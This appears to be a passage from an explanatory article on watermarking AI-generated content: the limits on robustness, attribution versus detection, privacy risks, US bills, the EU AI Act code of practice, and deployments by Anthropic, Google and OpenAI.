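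The measurements are encouraging. *PMark* (2025) tested watermarks against paraphrase of whole paragraphs, which made most earlier ones nearly useless. One version of its semantic watermark still had a detection rate above 75% with 1% false positives, on two models and two sets of texts. However, the paraphraser was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. In its authors' comparison, the dual-embedding method had the highest detection rates after translation and competitive rates after paraphrase. The watermark in *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) is robust to strong paraphrase and guaranteed not to distort the text.

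In August 2026, Aaronson judged that semantic watermarking "actually seems to work, albeit with no theoretical guarantees". He hopes it will make removal a lot harder, but adds that Zhang and colleagues' result still suggests no method will be completely foolproof. False positives may also be harder to control. Ten sentences about the same football match have related meanings and may land in the same region, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Gumma and colleagues themselves describe producing a stable, well-calibrated signal for a whole document as a central challenge.

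Both theorems also apply to watermarks placed in the meaning of a text. Theorem 11 covers a semantic watermark if it is undetectable, and the random walk only has to preserve the text's quality, not its meaning. A semantic watermark can still force the attacker to change what the text says. That matters little to a student who needs any good essay on the causes of the First World War, but it's a real obstacle for someone who wants to spread one particular false story.

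## What the limits mean for laws and labelling

Whether a removable watermark is worth having depends on how many people have a reason to remove it. Zhao and colleagues list filtering training data and fighting misinformation among the uses of watermarks. People have little reason to remove a watermark that is used to filter training data, but some have a strong reason to remove one that helps fight misinformation.

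### Filtering training data and fighting disinformation

AI companies train their models on material from the public web, and a growing share of that material comes from other models. Training on too much model output can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models is worse than the last.

Imagine that a company has collected ten million web pages and that AI wrote three million of them. Four in five of the AI pages still carry a detectable mark, and the detector wrongly flags one human page in a thousand. If the company deletes every flagged page, it loses 2.4 million AI pages and 7,000 human ones, and the AI share of the collection falls from 30% to about 8%. The errors do little harm, and hardly anyone who posted those pages had a reason to hide where the text came from. (Someone trying to plant advertising in future models would have one.)

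This assumes that one detector can recognise every company's watermark. Zhao and colleagues point out that without a common standard, each company can identify only its own output. If the company's own models wrote a third of the AI pages, its detector would remove 800,000 of them and leave the AI share at about 24%. The company could run twenty firms' detectors, but if each had the same error rate, together they would wrongly flag about 2% of the human pages. Zhao and colleagues think a shared standard may require legislation and international agreements as well as cooperation between companies.

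Suppose a well-funded group wants to spread a false story about a failing bank through thousands of social media posts. A thirty-word post has only about 30 bits of entropy, often too little for reliable detection even if nobody edits it. For longer articles, the group can paraphrase the text with an open model that adds no watermark, or use such a model from the start. If the detector is public, the group can also test every article and publish only those it doesn't flag. A watermark might expose a careless member of the group, but it won't stop the campaign.

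Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that make an ordinary image look watermarked to the detector. The group could use one to pass off a genuine photograph of its own wrongdoing as an AI fake.

### Blaming a model for something it didn't write

A watermark is unforgeable if nobody without the generation key can produce new content that passes as the model's own. Unforgeability matters when people use the watermark as evidence against the model's company, but it conflicts with robustness.

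Suppose a user asks a model for a 300-word leaflet about a painkiller that includes the sentence "Do not take more than eight tablets a day". The user deletes the word "not" and publishes the result. A robust detector should still find the mark, because the other 299 words are unchanged. If a court took the mark as proof of authorship, the model's developer would be held responsible for dangerous advice that the model never gave. A detector that no longer found the mark after a one-word edit would avoid this mistake, but it would also let a cheating student avoid detection by changing one word.

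Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping one watermark and running two tests on it. The detection test still works after edits and shows that the model probably helped produce the content. The attribution test accepts only an exact copy of the model's output. The altered leaflet would pass the first test and fail the second, so people would know the model was probably involved but couldn't blame it for the wording.

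The attribution test can use a digital signature, which only the company can create with its private key but anyone can check with the matching public key. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues have hidden such signatures in a language model's text while keeping the watermark undetectable. But Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Watermarking*, a study of US and EU policy documents, that the vast majority of marking methods in use can be forged and are therefore unfit for blaming a company.

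A company's own claim to have made something can be just as doubtful. With many schemes, a dishonest company could construct a key that makes a person's drawing appear watermarked. According to Zhao and colleagues, some schemes can prevent this by requiring the company to publish a commitment to its key in advance, which fixes the key without revealing it.

### Who can run the detector

Anyone can safely run an attribution test based on signatures, because the public key doesn't help a forger. A robust detection test is harder to share. In many schemes the same key embeds and detects the mark, so anyone who can detect it can also forge it.

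The company could instead keep the key and let people submit content to an online service for checking. But an attacker could then edit a text and resubmit it until the mark disappeared. A precise score would make this easier than a yes-or-no answer, since it shows which edits are working. The December 2025 codes would help, because their guarantee against a limited share of edits holds even when the editor has the detection key.

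Zhao and colleagues see no harm in publishing the key if the watermark only has to preserve quality and give few errors on unedited content. A published key would suit the training-data filter, but a fact-checker facing the disinformation group needs a detector that the group can't query.

A drawback of restricted access is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs the service. Fábrega and colleagues note that the operator could return false answers, and that none of the policy documents they studied discussed who the operator should be.

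### Hidden marks and privacy

A mark can carry more than the fact that AI made something. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone alive a different number, and the image watermark that Gunn and colleagues tested carried 512 bits through many attacks. Zhao and colleagues warn that a company could secretly put a user's identity into every image. If the user posted one of those images from an anonymous account, anyone with access to the detector could link the account to the user.

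Organisations have already used similar methods to identify whistleblowers, for example by sending each recipient a copy of an email with slightly different spacing. An undetectable watermark would make such tracking harder to discover, because the user has no efficient way to find the mark. Undetectability preserves the quality of the output, but it also helps a company hide its misuse of the watermark. The risk is smaller for text for now, since practical text watermarks carry only a few bits of information.

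### The gap between bills and technology

Zhao and colleagues quote earlier advice that laws should "align with the capabilities and limitations of current watermarking technology". Fábrega and colleagues compared 43 bills and laws from the US and the EU, dated from January 2022 to January 2025, with what the technology can and cannot do. Only seven of the 43 had passed. Miranda Christ is one of the study's four authors. Gunn is not, but is acknowledged for extensive discussions early in the project.

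Fourteen of the documents required AI providers to mark all their output. Providers cannot follow such a rule literally, because some answers, such as the opening sentence of *Moby Dick*, have a fixed wording and so cannot carry a mark.

Robustness was the only technical property that any of the documents mentioned. Ten mentioned it, in phrases such as "permanent or unable to be easily removed", but none specified which edits a mark must survive. This gives developers little guidance, because one image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, and another the reverse. Six of the bills called for marks to be as robust as technically feasible. That standard changes with every advance in research and, taken to the extreme, would favour a visible mark so large that it ruined the picture.

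Seven bills banned people from removing marks. But people can remove some marks by accident when they use ordinary software to compress a photo or tidy the spaces in a document. A ban could also cover researchers like Zhang and colleagues, who tested watermarks by removing them. Only the Ohio bill limited its ban to people trying to conceal that the content came from AI.

Of the fourteen bills that required hidden marks, only two mentioned a way to detect them. One was California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, which became law in 2024 and was due to take effect in 2026. It requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a public detection tool, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The disclosure must include the date and time of creation, which the tool shows to anyone who checks the file.

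California's marking rule leaves out text, and Aaronson doesn't know why. Including text would have caused a practical problem, because a date and time to the nearest minute within a ten-year period takes about 23 bits, more than practical text watermarks can usually hold.

### The EU rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, as well as images, audio and video, in a machine-readable format that discloses its artificial origin. This duty began on 2 August 2026, and the transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission's page on a voluntary code for meeting the duty. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the same dates after the EU approved its final amendments to the Act in July.

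The code calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", which is close to the wording Fábrega and colleagues criticise. But it handles detection much better than most of the older bills. Companies that sign it must provide detection tools, usually for free. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and restricts it to specialists. Another firm, Slaughter and May, says the code keeps tools for recognising AI content after someone has stripped its marks optional, on the grounds that they are immature.

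The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the section on marking by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### What the companies have deployed

Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August 2026 and gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. By early December the watermark covered Claude's current models and many older ones worldwide, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It may be unreliable on some older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

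Google uses SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini models, as well as images, audio and video. Google DeepMind tested the text version on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

OpenAI had a working version of Aaronson's scheme years earlier but didn't release it. Aaronson says the company's leaders mostly feared losing customers to a competitor that didn't watermark. Fábrega and colleagues list other concerns that OpenAI gave, including false positives, easy removal and stigma for non-native speakers who have good reasons to use a model. OpenAI has now signed the EU code's section on marking, and Aaronson wrote in August that it seemed to be planning to follow Anthropic. Neither fact shows which scheme OpenAI will use.

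Claude's and Gemini's text watermarks descend from Aaronson's scheme, not Gunn's. Anthropic says its pattern is undetectable to the reader, which is a much weaker claim than saying that no efficient test can detect it. The robustness proofs for pseudorandom codes don't apply to these watermarks, but Zhang and colleagues' limit covers any watermark with few false positives. Gunn doesn't appear to have commented publicly on these deployments or on the EU rules.

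Anthropic acknowledges that rewriting every word removes the mark, and says that a mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Some answers leave no room for a mark, so no text watermark could comply with Article 50(2) if regulators applied that rule to every output.

In August, Aaronson expected that anyone would be able to check text for Claude's mark. In early December the detector was still in private preview, open to approved regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some others. Restricting access makes it harder for attackers to test their edits, but also excludes most of the public. Aaronson had complained that Google's restrictions left academics unable to check their students' work.

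### The case against deployment and the case for it

People may put too much trust in whatever carries no mark. Suppose AI wrote 400 of 1,000 student essays and the detector finds marks in 300 of those 400. AI wrote 100 of the 700 unmarked essays, or about 14%, compared with 40% of all the essays, so a missing mark is some evidence of a human author. But those 100 probably include essays by the students who worked hardest to hide their cheating. The disinformation group makes sure that nothing it publishes is marked, so a missing mark is no evidence that a human wrote its text.

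Watermarks can also burden honest users. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that users can't turn Claude's mark off. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every word, so the essay carries a full watermark even though the argument is the student's own. Another student could have Claude write the whole essay, paraphrase it with an open model and hand in unmarked text. A school that treated the mark as proof of cheating would punish the first student and miss the second.

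In the comments on Aaronson's post, Danylo Yakymenko argued that watermarks won't stop real criminals and could help large AI companies strengthen their hold on the market. Another reader, AlexT, predicted that companies would eventually add user IDs, whatever they promise now. Anthropic says that its mark contains nothing about the user, but that applies only to Claude. The blogger John Gruber objected that watermarking corrupts the writing. This is the weakest of the complaints, because even without a watermark, the model picks at random among acceptable wordings.

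Aaronson accepts that watermarks are easy to remove but agrees with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that watermarking will do more good than harm. Many students who cheat won't bother to paraphrase, and a watermark gives teachers better evidence than a guess based on style. Aaronson also argues that a legal duty was needed, because a company could lose customers if it marked its text and its competitors didn't.

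That is a good case for deploying watermarks, but not for treating their results as conclusive. A teacher who finds a mark still has to ask how the student used the model. A detector that finds no mark should report "no mark found", never "written by a person".
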